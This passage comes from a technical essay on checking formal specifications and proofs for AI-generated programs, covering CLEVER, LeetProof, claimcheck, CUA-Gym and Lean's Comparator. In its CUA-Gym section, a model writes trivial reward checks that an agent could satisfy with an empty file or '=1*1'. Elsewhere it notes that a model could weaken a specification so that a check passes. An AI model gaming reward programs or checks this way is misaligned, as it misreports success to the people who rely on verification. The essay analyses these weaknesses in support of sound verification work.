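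The other repair is a *witness implementation*, a program with a proof that it meets the specification. If the reference and the generated specification each have one, both can be satisfied, so the two sides of the theorem cannot both be false for every program. This works for recursive references too, but someone has to write the program and the proof. The references for entries 49 and 67 have no witness, so looking for one would have exposed them before anyone used them.

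### Scores by target

The agents' results depend heavily on which specification their programs had to meet. In the table, an entry is sound if the audit found no fault that would invalidate the proof.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program proved against the reference (of 161) | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| The same, sound entries only (of 78) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| Program proved against the agent's own specification, description only (of 161) | 144 | 142 | 123 |
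| The same, with guidelines and test cases (of 161) | 148 | 142 | 119 |
| Solved end to end by CLEVER's rule (of 161) | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| Solved end to end with a specification judged valid, sound entries only (of 157) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

Claude solved 59 entries, four of them only after writing several versions of the specification. All 59 have sound reference specifications. In the original evaluation, older models with ten minutes per task solved one entry.

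Most of the rise from 104 to 148 comes from faulty references that no program, or no correct program, could meet, rather than from Claude writing itself easy specifications. Claude succeeded on 90% of the sound references and 92% of its own guided specifications, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the sound references than on its own specifications.

### Why proofs exposed only half of the faults

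Trying to prove a program against a faulty reference does not always reveal the fault. Claude's proof attempts exposed 44 of the 81 faulty entries (counting the one with the faulty helper), GPT-5.4's exposed 41, and Kimi's exposed 39. On most of the others, the proof succeeded.

As with any contract, a reference specification that is impossible to satisfy makes proofs fail, but one that is too weak doesn't. Even a reference that describes the wrong task may go unnoticed, because the agent reads it before writing the program and can write code that matches the mistake.

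Claude proved a program correct for 13 of the 17 entries with a type of fault that usually loosens the reference, and for 21 of the other 64. The classification is rough. For example, the bracket error in the triangle task also loosens its reference but is counted among the 64.

CLEVER's developers had the same difficulty. The benchmark came with complete correctness proofs for only four entries. One of these is entry 72, the palindrome task, where a program that always returns false can satisfy the reference specification. The published program was correct, so its proof succeeded without revealing that the reference was too weak.

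Claude proved 104 programs against reference specifications, but 34 of them were for faulty entries. Lean checked the proofs correctly and Claude could not change the references, yet those 34 proofs did not establish that the programs did what the descriptions asked. An error in a reference affects every program checked against it. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of the faults that the proofs had missed.

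### Who checked the agents' verdicts

An agent that cannot complete a proof can easily blame the reference, so its verdict needs outside support. The final list of faults comes from Claude's runs, but the researchers checked it by hand, settled the entries on which the runs disagreed, and added the faulty helper function. Claude's equivalence verdicts had mostly missed that fault because its own specifications used the same function. CLEVER's authors, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in their own benchmark, then carried out their review.

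The other two agents' verdicts provide a further check on the list, because the researchers did not use them to compile it. Of the 81 faulty entries, GPT-5.4 flagged the reference as wrong in 76 and Kimi in 62, and at least one of them did so in 77. GPT-5.4 also flagged eight references that the list treats as sound. Five of these are among the mismatches, where an error is hard to distinguish from an unusual reading.

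Seven times, an agent did prove its specification equivalent to the reference of a faulty entry. Two of these proofs were the vacuous ones, and two relied on the faulty helper. In the other three, the agent's specification contained the same error as the reference. The model may have made the same mistake as a person independently, or picked it up in training. An equivalence proof will not reveal an error that both specifications share. For one of the three, test cases exposed the error when GPT-5.4 tried again.

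CLEVER was public before these models were released, so its references may have been in their training data. But a model that had memorized the references would be more likely to reproduce their errors than to flag them. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, whose stated knowledge cutoff predates the benchmark, on 16 random entries. It flagged seven of the nine faulty references and none of the others.

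The success rate of 96.2% has less support. It counts an entry as solved if Claude proved its program against its own specification and that specification was valid. A specification could count as valid without matching the reference, as long as the agent attributed the difference to a faulty reference or to another legitimate reading. The researchers inspected Claude's work and thought highly of it, but the CLEVER team reviewed the faults in the benchmark, not the agents' specifications. Later attempts to write and prove programs also revealed defects in some of Claude's specifications that the agents had missed at the equivalence stage.

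## LeetProof: testing a specification before any code is written

Sosso and colleagues found most of CLEVER's faults by comparing each reference specification with a second one. A developer who asks a model for a program usually has only one specification. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) propose testing that specification on examples. Their system, LeetProof, comes from the National University of Singapore, ETH Zürich and Neapolis University Pafos. It turns an English task into a Lean specification, tests the specification, then writes a program and proves that it meets the specification.

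LeetProof tests the specification before any program exists, and it revises each piece of work only within its own stage. The model therefore cannot weaken the specification when a later proof fails, something VeriGen-C's joint rewrites allowed.

### Three checks on every example

A language model drafts the specification and about ten examples, each pairing an input with its expected output. Some examples come from the task description, and the model makes up the rest. The draft must compile, and a model acting as a judge reviews it for common mistakes. LeetProof then runs three checks on each example.

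| Check | What must be true | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The input meets the precondition | The precondition is too strong, or the example is bad |
| Expected output | The expected output meets the postcondition | The postcondition is too strong or wrong, or the example is bad |
| Uniqueness | No other output meets the postcondition | The postcondition is too weak |

For an example with input *x* and expected output *y*, the checks are that Pre(*x*) holds, Post(*x*, *y*) holds, and Post(*x*, *y*′) fails for every *y*′ different from *y*.

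There are usually infinitely many other outputs, so LeetProof searches for a wrong one that the postcondition accepts using *property-based testing*, which generates random values and looks for one that breaks a stated property. It tries random outputs first and then small changes to the expected output, because the wrong outputs that a weak postcondition accepts often resemble the right one. It makes these changes by swapping true and false, shifting numbers slightly, and changing, deleting or inserting list items.

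If the search finds another output that the postcondition accepts, the model gets it as a counterexample and revises the specification. If the search finds nothing, LeetProof counts the check as passed without a proof. Skipping that proof can let a weak specification through, but it can't make the final proof of the program invalid, because the final proof doesn't rely on these checks. Feng's team also tried proving the checks formally, and found that even simple ones took a lot of work to prove in Lean.

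### The rotated array

One LeetProof task, from the programming-practice site LeetCode, is to decide whether an array is either sorted or a rotation of a sorted array, made by moving some items from the front to the back. For example, [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] qualifies because it is a rotation of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], but [2, 1, 3, 4] doesn't.

The specification defines this using *drops*, which are places where an item is larger than the one after it, with the first item counted as coming after the last. An array qualifies if it has at most one drop. For example, [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] qualifies because its only drop is from 5 to 1, but [2, 1, 3, 4] doesn't because it has two, from 2 to 1 and from 4 back round to 2.

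With `rotSorted` standing for this condition, a draft of the specification was:

```
precondition:   nums.size > 1
postcondition:  result = true → rotSorted nums
```

The postcondition is "if the result is true, then the array is sorted and rotated". In one example, the input is [1, 2, 3] and the expected output is true.

1. **Input.** The array has three items, so it meets the precondition.
2. **Expected output.** The result is true, so the array must qualify. Its only drop is from 3 back round to 1, so it does.
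3. **Uniqueness.** The only other possible output is false. The postcondition then becomes "if false equals true, then the array is sorted and rotated". Its condition never holds, so the statement is true and the postcondition accepts false. The check fails.

Without this check, a program that always answered false would have passed verification. The repair is to replace the arrow with "if and only if":

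```
postcondition:  result = true ↔ rotSorted nums
```

For the input [1, 2, 3] and the output false, the left side is now false and the right side is true, so the postcondition rejects the output.

The choice of example matters, as two further arrays show.

| Input | Output | Draft (`→`) | Repaired (`↔`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] | true (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| [3, 4, 5, 1, 2] | false | accepts | rejects |
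| [2, 1, 3, 4] | true | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 1, 3, 4] | false (correct) | accepts | accepts |

On [2, 1, 3, 4], the draft accepts the correct answer and rejects the other, so it passes all three checks. If every example had been an array that doesn't qualify, LeetProof would have accepted the draft. The draft's precondition was also too strong, since it excluded arrays with fewer than two items. The example [1, 2, 3] can't expose this error, but an example with the input [7] would fail the input check. The final version has no precondition.

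### Results on VERINA

Feng and colleagues generated specifications for 188 of VERINA's 189 tasks. They used Aristotle, an AI prover, to try to prove each one equivalent to VERINA's reference specification, and inspected the rest by hand.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Reference at fault | 16 |
| Preconditions differ, but both are valid | 14 |
| Description has several readings | 3 |
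| Generated specification too strong | 2 |
| Generated specification wrong | 3 |

The first four rows add up to 183 tasks, which the researchers report as 97.4% semantic accuracy. Proofs support 150 of these, or about 80% of all the tasks. The other 33 depend on the judgement of the system's developers. The VERINA team has since addressed 15 of the 16 faults in its references, which supports the largest group of those judgements.

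Most of this accuracy came from the model rather than the random tests, which caught two of the seven faulty specifications that the judge had missed.

The tests found more problems when Feng's team ran them on the benchmarks' own reference specifications, using the examples supplied with each benchmark and no language model. Within a day, on one laptop, the tests found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER. Aristotle's equivalence checks raised VERINA's total to 16, which made 34 problems in the two benchmarks' 350 entries, or roughly 10%. The tests took nine minutes to find the 13 problems in VERINA, while the equivalence checks took about eight hours.

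Twelve of the 16 faulty reference specifications in VERINA were too weak, a fault that attempts to prove a program correct tend to miss. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues had several provers try to verify VERINA's reference programs, which exposed only six faulty entries.

### Eighteen entries and eighty

On CLEVER, the tests flagged 18 entries, and the later audit listed 80 faulty references, including 14 of those 18. For example, the reference for entry 69 accepts a program that always returns −1, and the one for entry 7 accepts an empty list as the output for every input.

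Of the other four, entry 9 has a fault in its program, not its specification. The audit classed the references for entries 29, 30 and 96 as sound, though it considered the descriptions of 29 and 30 open to another valid reading. Thakur and colleagues, who had tried to keep specifications with vacuous solutions out of CLEVER, acknowledged all 18 findings.

Feng's team and the audit may have flagged the same entry for different faults. Feng's team classed entries 44 and 49 as too weak, whereas the audit found that no program could meet them when an input is 0. The tests may therefore have found fewer than 14 of the faults that the audit found.

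That leaves 66 faulty references that the tests did not flag. Some of the faults appear only on inputs that ordinary examples are unlikely to include. For example, entries 100 and 106 require a list of length *n*, which is impossible if *n* is negative. The three checks use only the inputs in the examples, so trying more random outputs would not reveal these faults.

In other cases, a wrong specification gives the right answer on many inputs. Entry 103 requires an average rounded to the nearest whole number, but its reference rounds down. Both give the same result when the average is already whole, so an example with such an average can't expose the error.

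Some specifications are also hard to test by running them. For example, if a postcondition requires that *some* number *k* satisfies a condition, the tool has to rule out every possible *k* to show that the postcondition wrongly rejects an output. Feng and colleagues added a procedure that looks for a limit on *k*, such as the length of a list, proves that the limit is valid and then tries every value below it. This works for many specifications about arrays, but not where *k* has no limit. A few CLEVER reference specifications also define the correct result using the program's results on other inputs, so a single input and output isn't enough to test them.

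These explanations don't account for entry 72, the palindrome task. Its reference also accepts a program that always returns false, so any example whose answer is true should have exposed the flaw, as in the rotated-array task. Entry 72 is not among the 18, and Feng and colleagues do not explain why.

The audit was thorough but cost more than random testing. Claude's proof attempts averaged $2.26 each, and the researchers made several per entry. Random testing is cheap enough to run after every change to a specification, but passing it is weak evidence that the specification is right.

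### Older ways to test a specification

Specifications that hold for the wrong reason came up earlier in hardware design. Engineers use *model checking*, in which a program checks whether a property holds in all of a design's possible behaviours. A typical property is that every request is eventually followed by a grant. If nothing in the design ever sends a request, the property holds, but this doesn't show that grants work.

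In 1997, Beer and colleagues described a method for detecting such *vacuous* passes. When a pass is not vacuous, the method also produces an "interesting witness", which here would be a run that satisfies the property and contains a request. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* extends the method to a much wider class of specifications.

As in the rotated-array task, an "if … then" statement is true because its condition is false. But vacuity detection needs a finished design and shows only whether that design exercises the property. LeetProof needs no program, because it checks what the specification would allow any program to do.

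Suppose a contract for sorting requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it vacuously. A program that always returns [1, 2] is just as useless, but a vacuity check would not catch it because the output contains a real pair of numbers in the right order. For the input [3, 1, 2], where the expected output is [1, 2, 3], the contract accepts both wrong outputs, and the uniqueness check needs to find only one of them.

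LeetProof's closest predecessor is the *symbolic testing* that Lahiri applied to Dafny contracts in 2024. Like Spec-Harness, his tool replaces the body of a method with one fixed input and output. Dafny must then prove that the contract holds for the expected output and fail to prove it for up to five altered outputs. The contract's score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails. The shared-elements contract, which accepted incomplete answers, scored 0.6.

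The main difference is that Lahiri uses proof where LeetProof uses random search. A Dafny proof establishes that the contract accepts the expected output, whereas a random search can miss a counterexample. But the solver may need help to find a proof, and Lahiri's script for shared elements had to include extra assertions to guide it. His tool could handle only 64 of 153 contracts, partly because it couldn't yet parse all of them. He also used the scores to evaluate existing contracts, whereas LeetProof sends a failed draft back to the model.

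Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes a newer version of the proof-based approach. Agents wrote small tests, such as sorting a list of three numbers, for every algorithm in a collection called AutoCLRS. A verifier then had to prove that each test always succeeds, which it can do only if the algorithm's specification is precise enough. The tests exposed several gaps, which agents repaired using criticism from the researchers.

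A third approach alters the program instead of the output. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model write contracts for existing C code. Their tool then makes altered versions of the code, for example by changing an operator or removing a statement. It discards any version that compiles to the same machine code as the original, since it probably behaves the same way. Frama-C tries to verify the rest against the contract, and most should fail if the contract is strong.

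If fewer than 75% of the altered programs fail, the model is given one that passed and has to write a clause that captures how it differs from the original. With GPT-5 on 50 C programs, this step raised the generated contracts' average coverage of hand-written reference clauses from 63% to 76%.

FormalBench scores Java contracts in a similar way, and its developers compared the scores with human judgement in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025). Eight contracts that people considered complete rejected 91% of the altered programs on average, while twelve considered incomplete still rejected 77%. So a contract can reject most of the altered programs and still leave out something important.

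As with Spec-Harness and SpecRL, a contract that copies a bug in the original program can score well. LeetProof avoids this because its model has no code to copy when it writes the specification.

### When the model writes the examples too

LeetProof still needs a source for its examples. If the model that wrote the specification also wrote the examples, a misreading of the task can affect both.

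Suppose a model in LeetProof repeats GPT-4's earlier mistake of keeping one copy of each duplicated element instead of removing every copy. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it gives the expected output as [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of [1, 3, 4]. The input is allowed, the specification accepts the expected output, and, if the specification also fixes the order of the elements, it rejects every other output. All three checks then pass, because none of them compares the example with the request.

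Something similar happened with the three wrong specifications in the VERINA experiment. Each restricted the output too much in some edge cases, for instance by applying an input limit to the output as well. The examples the model had written all happened to satisfy the extra restrictions, so the checks found no fault. Feng and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of testing.

A person can remedy this by supplying at least some of the examples. If the user gives [1, 3, 4] as the expected output, the misread specification fails immediately. A user can also review the model's examples, which Feng's team count as a benefit of their method. Someone who can't read Lean can still see that [1, 2, 3, 4] is the wrong answer. But a reviewer sees only the cases the model generated, so a fault will remain if it affects only an edge case that the model left out and the reviewer doesn't think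 of.

People get examples wrong too. In the dataset Lahiri studied, someone had copied tests by hand and entered the cube of 5 as 25. A correct specification reveals such a mistake by failing the expected-output check. A person should then decide whether to change the example or the specification, because a model left to make the check pass might change the correct specification to fit the wrong example.

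### Tasks with several correct outputs

The uniqueness check assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Lahiri notes that [5, 4] is as good an answer as [4, 5] to the shared-elements example. A correct specification for that task accepts both, so LeetProof would reject it as too weak if the search tried [5, 4].

This probably explains why LeetProof flagged CLEVER entries 29 and 30, whose references allow the output in any order. Feng's team classed both as underspecified. That is reasonable if the user expected the original order, but the descriptions don't require that order.

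Like the equivalence score, the check encourages a model to add requirements that nobody asked for. In the VERINA experiment, two specifications were too strong because they included such requirements, for example a rule for breaking ties. This does little harm if LeetProof writes a program to meet the stricter specification, since the user would still accept its results. It does more harm if someone uses the specification to judge other programs, because the specification will reject correct ones.

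Feng and colleagues' general definition does not have this problem, because it requires a specification to accept every intended output and reject all others, however many intended outputs there are. They narrowed the definition to a single intended output because most programming puzzles have only one answer. They also chose most of the 50 problems in their main experiment partly because they have a single answer. LeetProof fully proved 28 programs in that experiment, at up to $5 each, but this doesn't show how it handles other tasks.

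For tasks with several correct answers, a person could instead list particular outputs that the specification must reject, as VERINA does with its negative tests. Another option is to show the user any extra output the search finds and ask whether it is acceptable. The user can decide in a few seconds whether [5, 4] is acceptable, and the answer shows whether the specification is too weak or the task has more than one solution.

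## Claimcheck: describing a specification without seeing the requirement

LeetProof's examples can miss a misreading of the requirement if the model that wrote the specification also wrote the examples. Claimcheck, a tool that Amster and colleagues published in October 2026, checks the specification against the English requirement itself. One model, the *translator*, reads the specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees, without seeing the requirement. A second model, the *judge*, compares this description with the requirement, without seeing the specification. It decides whether the two express the same guarantee and, if they don't, names the difference.

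A simpler check would show one model both the requirement and the specification and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that seeing the requirement biases the model. If the requirement is to sort a list, the model is likely to read the specification as a description of sorting, even when the specification doesn't fully describe it. Prompting the model to read the specification literally may not prevent this. Claimcheck avoids the bias because its translator never sees the requirement.

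Researchers have translated specifications back into English before. Zeng and colleagues did so for the tournament-bracket problem, for example. Amster's team also measured whether this translation works better than asking one model to compare the specification with the requirement.

### The wrong end of the array

One requirement in their test set is to remove the front element from an array `a` and return the resulting array `c`. The contract accepts any array that isn't empty and has this postcondition:

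```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, `a[i..j]` means the elements from position `i` up to, but not including, position `j`, and `c[..]` means the whole of `c`. For the input [7, 8, 9], the contract requires `c` to equal `a[0..2]`, which is [7, 8] and drops the last element. The correct slice is `a[1..]`, which gives [8, 9].

The mistake is easy to overlook because the contract's slice has the right length, one element shorter than the array. The translator, which hadn't been told which element should be removed, wrote that `c` contains "all elements except the last one". The judge compared this with the requirement to remove the front element and disputed the match. A single example, [7, 8, 9] to [8, 9], would also have exposed the error, but claimcheck doesn't require anyone to supply one.

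### The test set

The test set has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. The specifications are written in Dafny (362), Lean (1,296), and two other proof assistants, Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). The Dafny pairs come from CloverBench, a collection of 62 textbook programs. The others are statements of competition mathematics problems from PutnamBench. The table shows the five kinds of Dafny pair for a program that swaps two integers, where `X` and `Y` are the inputs and `x` and `y` the outputs.

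| Kind | Requirement | Contract ensures | Match? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Swap two integers | `x == Y` and `y == X` | yes | 62 |
| Requirement changed | Assign the second integer to the first | the same | no | 62 |
| Contract changed | Swap two integers | the same, but only if `X` is 0 | no | 60 |
| Contract and code changed | Swap two integers | `x == X` and `y == Y` | no | 60 |
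| Harmless rewrite | Swap two integers | `(x == Y) && (y == X)` | yes | 118 |

In all 182 of the mismatched Dafny pairs, the program still verifies against its contract, so Dafny's verdict is no help in finding them.

About a third of the whole test set (1,029 pairs) consists of harmless rewrites, which change the text of a specification but not its meaning. Without them, every edited pair would be a mismatch, and a judge could score well just by rejecting specifications that looked edited. With the rewrites included, that judge would wrongly reject more than half of the 1,854 matching pairs. The researchers used Dafny and Lean to prove that each rewrite in those languages was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewriting rules that are valid for any statement, such as adding a double negation.

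### Results

The researchers report *macro recall*, the average of the share of matching pairs that the judge confirms and the share of mismatched pairs that it disputes. A judge that confirmed everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its macro recall would be 50%.

The evaluation compared claimcheck with two versions of the simpler check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the requirement and the specification together and answered yes or no. In the "informed" version, Sonnet also had a list of harmless rewrites and a list of mismatches to look for, as claimcheck's judge does. Claimcheck used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the translator and Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

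| Macro recall | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Informed single call | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain single call and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the informed one, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. On Dafny, it also detected slightly more of the bad specifications than the informed call did (94.5% against 92.3%). Its detection rate was up to 3.3 points lower than the informed call's on Isabelle and Rocq, and 7.5 points lower on Lean (88.4% against 95.9%). Of the 665 mismatched Lean pairs, claimcheck missed about 77 and the informed call missed about 27.

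Macro recall hides this because it counts a false alarm and a miss about equally. Suppose 20 of 100 Lean statements are wrong. At the measured rates, the informed single call would miss about one of the 20 and reject about 24 of the 80 correct ones. Claimcheck would miss about two and reject about 10 correct ones. Someone who has to investigate every rejection might well prefer claimcheck. The single call looks better for Lean as a last check before people rely on a proof.

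The informed call's main fault was that it rejected good specifications. This also fits poorly with the reason for building the tool, since a model that agreed too readily when it saw both texts should instead let bad specifications through.

### Changing what each model sees

A separate test gives better evidence for withholding the requirement from the translator. When the translator was shown the requirement, macro recall fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but detection of bad specifications fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the share of good ones confirmed stayed level or rose. This matches Amster and colleagues' prediction that a translator shown the requirement tends to report that the specification meets it.

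Showing the judge the specification as well as the translation lowered scores by 1.4 to 4.5 points because the judge rejected more of the good specifications. In the three proof assistants, the scores imply that it also caught somewhat more of the bad ones.

The researchers used this weaker variant to test other judges. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher with the translation than with a plain single call. DeepSeek-v4-pro, with its reasoning switched off, scored barely above chance on Lean with a single call (54.7) and 82.2 with the translation. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored between 92.2 and 95.6 with an informed single call, and adding the translation changed its score by less than a point in every language.

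So the translation may mostly help models that have trouble reading formal notation, and stronger models may not need it for specifications like these. On this test set, switching to a better judge helped more than adding the second step. Gemini's informed single call beat claimcheck with Sonnet as the judge in all four languages.

But the test isn't conclusive. The researchers don't report Gemini's results with the specification hidden, which was the better arrangement for Sonnet. At 95% there is also little room to improve, and many of the mismatches are easy to spot. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the mismatched pairs simply state the opposite of the original theorem. Every specification is a single contract or theorem, short enough to read in one go, so the translation might still help a strong model with longer ones. The translation also gives people who can't read Lean something to compare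 with the requirement.

An early version of claimcheck accidentally included each pair's name, such as `abs__C1`, in both of its prompts. The name showed how the researchers had made the pair. The single-call prompt did not include it, so the comparison was unfair. Amster and colleagues removed the names and discarded the earlier results.

### CUA-Gym's information barrier

*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar separation in a system that produces training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web software. Each task needs an instruction, a starting state (such as an open spreadsheet) and a reward program that scores the final state from 0 to 1. The reward program serves as the specification because it determines which results count as success.

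A *Generator* writes one script to set up the starting state and another to produce a correctly finished state, and a *Discriminator* writes the reward program. In early prototypes, the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts, and some of its checks were trivial. One set `chart_verified = True` and then awarded half the marks if `chart_verified` was true. Another gave 0.3 if a file called `report.xlsx` existed, so an agent could have earned those marks with an empty file. Wang and colleagues say that an agent that writes both the scripts and the reward program tends to check how it built the finished state rather than whether the task is done.

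They therefore put the two roles in separate processes with separate directories. The Discriminator can read the task description and inspect the starting and finished states, but it can't open the scripts that produced them. A scanner also rejects reward programs that contain any of six forbidden patterns, including the two above. The system accepts a task only if both scripts run, the reward program passes the scan, and it gives exactly 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished one. Otherwise, the two agents try again, for up to five rounds.

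The barrier's contribution to the improvement is unclear, because the scanner alone would catch both of those empty checks and Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison without the barrier. Weak checks still get through. In one published task, the agent must verify 50 currency conversions with formulas that multiply each amount by its exchange rate. The reward program only checks for an equals sign and an asterisk, so filling the column with `=1*1` would earn full marks for that part.

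The barrier doesn't prevent other ways for both agents to end up with the same error. They work from the same model-written description of the correct outcome. When the reward program gives the finished state less than full marks, the Generator is told to "fix golden_patch to match what the reward expects", where `golden_patch` is the script that builds the finished state. If the reward program is wrong, this could make the finished state wrong too. Both roles also run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default, so they may well misread an instruction in the same way.

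### How independent are two models?

Claimcheck has the same weakness. Hiding the requirement keeps it from biasing the translator's description, but the judge still has to interpret the requirement correctly. A good translator would report that GPT-4's contract for removing duplicated elements keeps one copy of each, but a judge that misread the request as GPT-4 did would accept the contract as a match.

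Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

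Six of the programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in the researchers' preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

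People who had never spoken to each other found the same parts of the problem difficult and made the same mistakes there. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

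In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

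Using different agents helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%). Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that drop came from outvoting one very poor program. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

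Models also often make the same mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random picks. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement comes from the questions. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that also holds for reading requirements, stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

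Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept a false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accepted 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, and found an average error correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Those correlations would raise the rate of shared false acceptances to 9.8% and 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the shared rate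 to 4.2%, a much larger improvement than switching families. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairing models from different families lowered the shared rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, about 30 times as many as expected from the average correlation between pairs of models.

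None of these studies tested how models read specifications, and claimcheck's test set can't show how often a judge repeats the writer's misreading. Amster and colleagues created its mismatches by editing correct pairs, or took them from a benchmark made the same way, so none came from a model's misreading. When they used Gemini as both translator and judge, the score changed by at most 1.1 points, which suggests that using one model for both roles does little harm with errors of this kind. Mathesis, an earlier comparison that they cite, used Lean statements that models had written and people had labelled. There, translating back scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while showing one model both texts scored 0.85. That experiment used DeepSeek-V3 throughout, so newer models might do better.

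## Comparator: a trusted theorem statement and an untrusted proof

Claimcheck tries to check whether a specification means what somebody asked for, but its judge can misread the request. Comparator, a tool for Lean proofs, leaves that question to people. A person writes the theorem statement, and Comparator checks that an untrusted proof proves exactly that statement. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), which develops Lean, first built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions. As in proof-carrying code, whoever relies on the proof decides what it has to prove.

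### Two files and five steps

The tool's documentation, Lean FRO's *Comparator*, calls the trusted file `Challenge.lean` and the untrusted one `Solution.lean`. The trusted file states the theorem and puts `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should go. Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, posted a minimal example in the forum thread *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025):

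```
-- Challenge.lean (trusted)
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q := sorry

-- Solution.lean (untrusted)
theorem mp : ∀ (P Q : Prop), P → (P → Q) → Q :=
  fun _ _ hp hpq => hpq hp
```

The theorem is that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. The last line is the proof, which applies the second assumption to the first.

Comparing the text of the two statements would not be enough, because a submission can keep a theorem's wording and change the definition of something the wording refers to. Comparator therefore works as follows:

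1. It compiles each file in a *sandbox*, which limits what a running program can change on the machine. Compiling Lean code can run arbitrary programs, so even opening a submission carries some risk.
2. A separate program exports each compiled result as plain data. Comparator reads only the export, since a malformed compiled file could attack the program that loads it.
3. It checks that the submission's statement is the same as the trusted one, along with every definition the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
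4. It checks that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so a proof with a gap fails here.
5. It replays the submission through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, through nanoda, a kernel that other people wrote independently.

The third step checks only what the statement depends on, so a solver can add any other definitions the proof needs. In the October 2025 thread *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), Böving explained that the comparison is syntactic, so a submission with `c = a + b` fails if the trusted file has `a + b = c`, although the two are obviously equivalent. CLEVER accepted any specification that was proved equivalent, but models often failed to find the proof. Comparator needs no such proof, but solvers have to copy the statement faithfully.

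Böving timed the process at 20 seconds on one processor core for a recent proof, including a recheck of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. That is acceptable for a final check but slow for reinforcement learning, where he guessed that a check should take a second or less. Rute, a former mathematician who had been asking for such a tool, replied that training would need a faster version too. Otherwise, he argued, developers would use weaker checks and unknowingly train their models to exploit them.

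### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's manual ranks Comparator as the strongest of four checks. The table summarises them from Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

| Check | What it adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Earlier results it relies on are complete, and library authors are honest |
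| Printing the axioms | Reveals gaps and extra axioms in those earlier results | Library authors are honest |
| lean4checker | Replays the stored proofs, which catches results that never went through the kernel properly | Nobody has changed how Lean interprets the statement |
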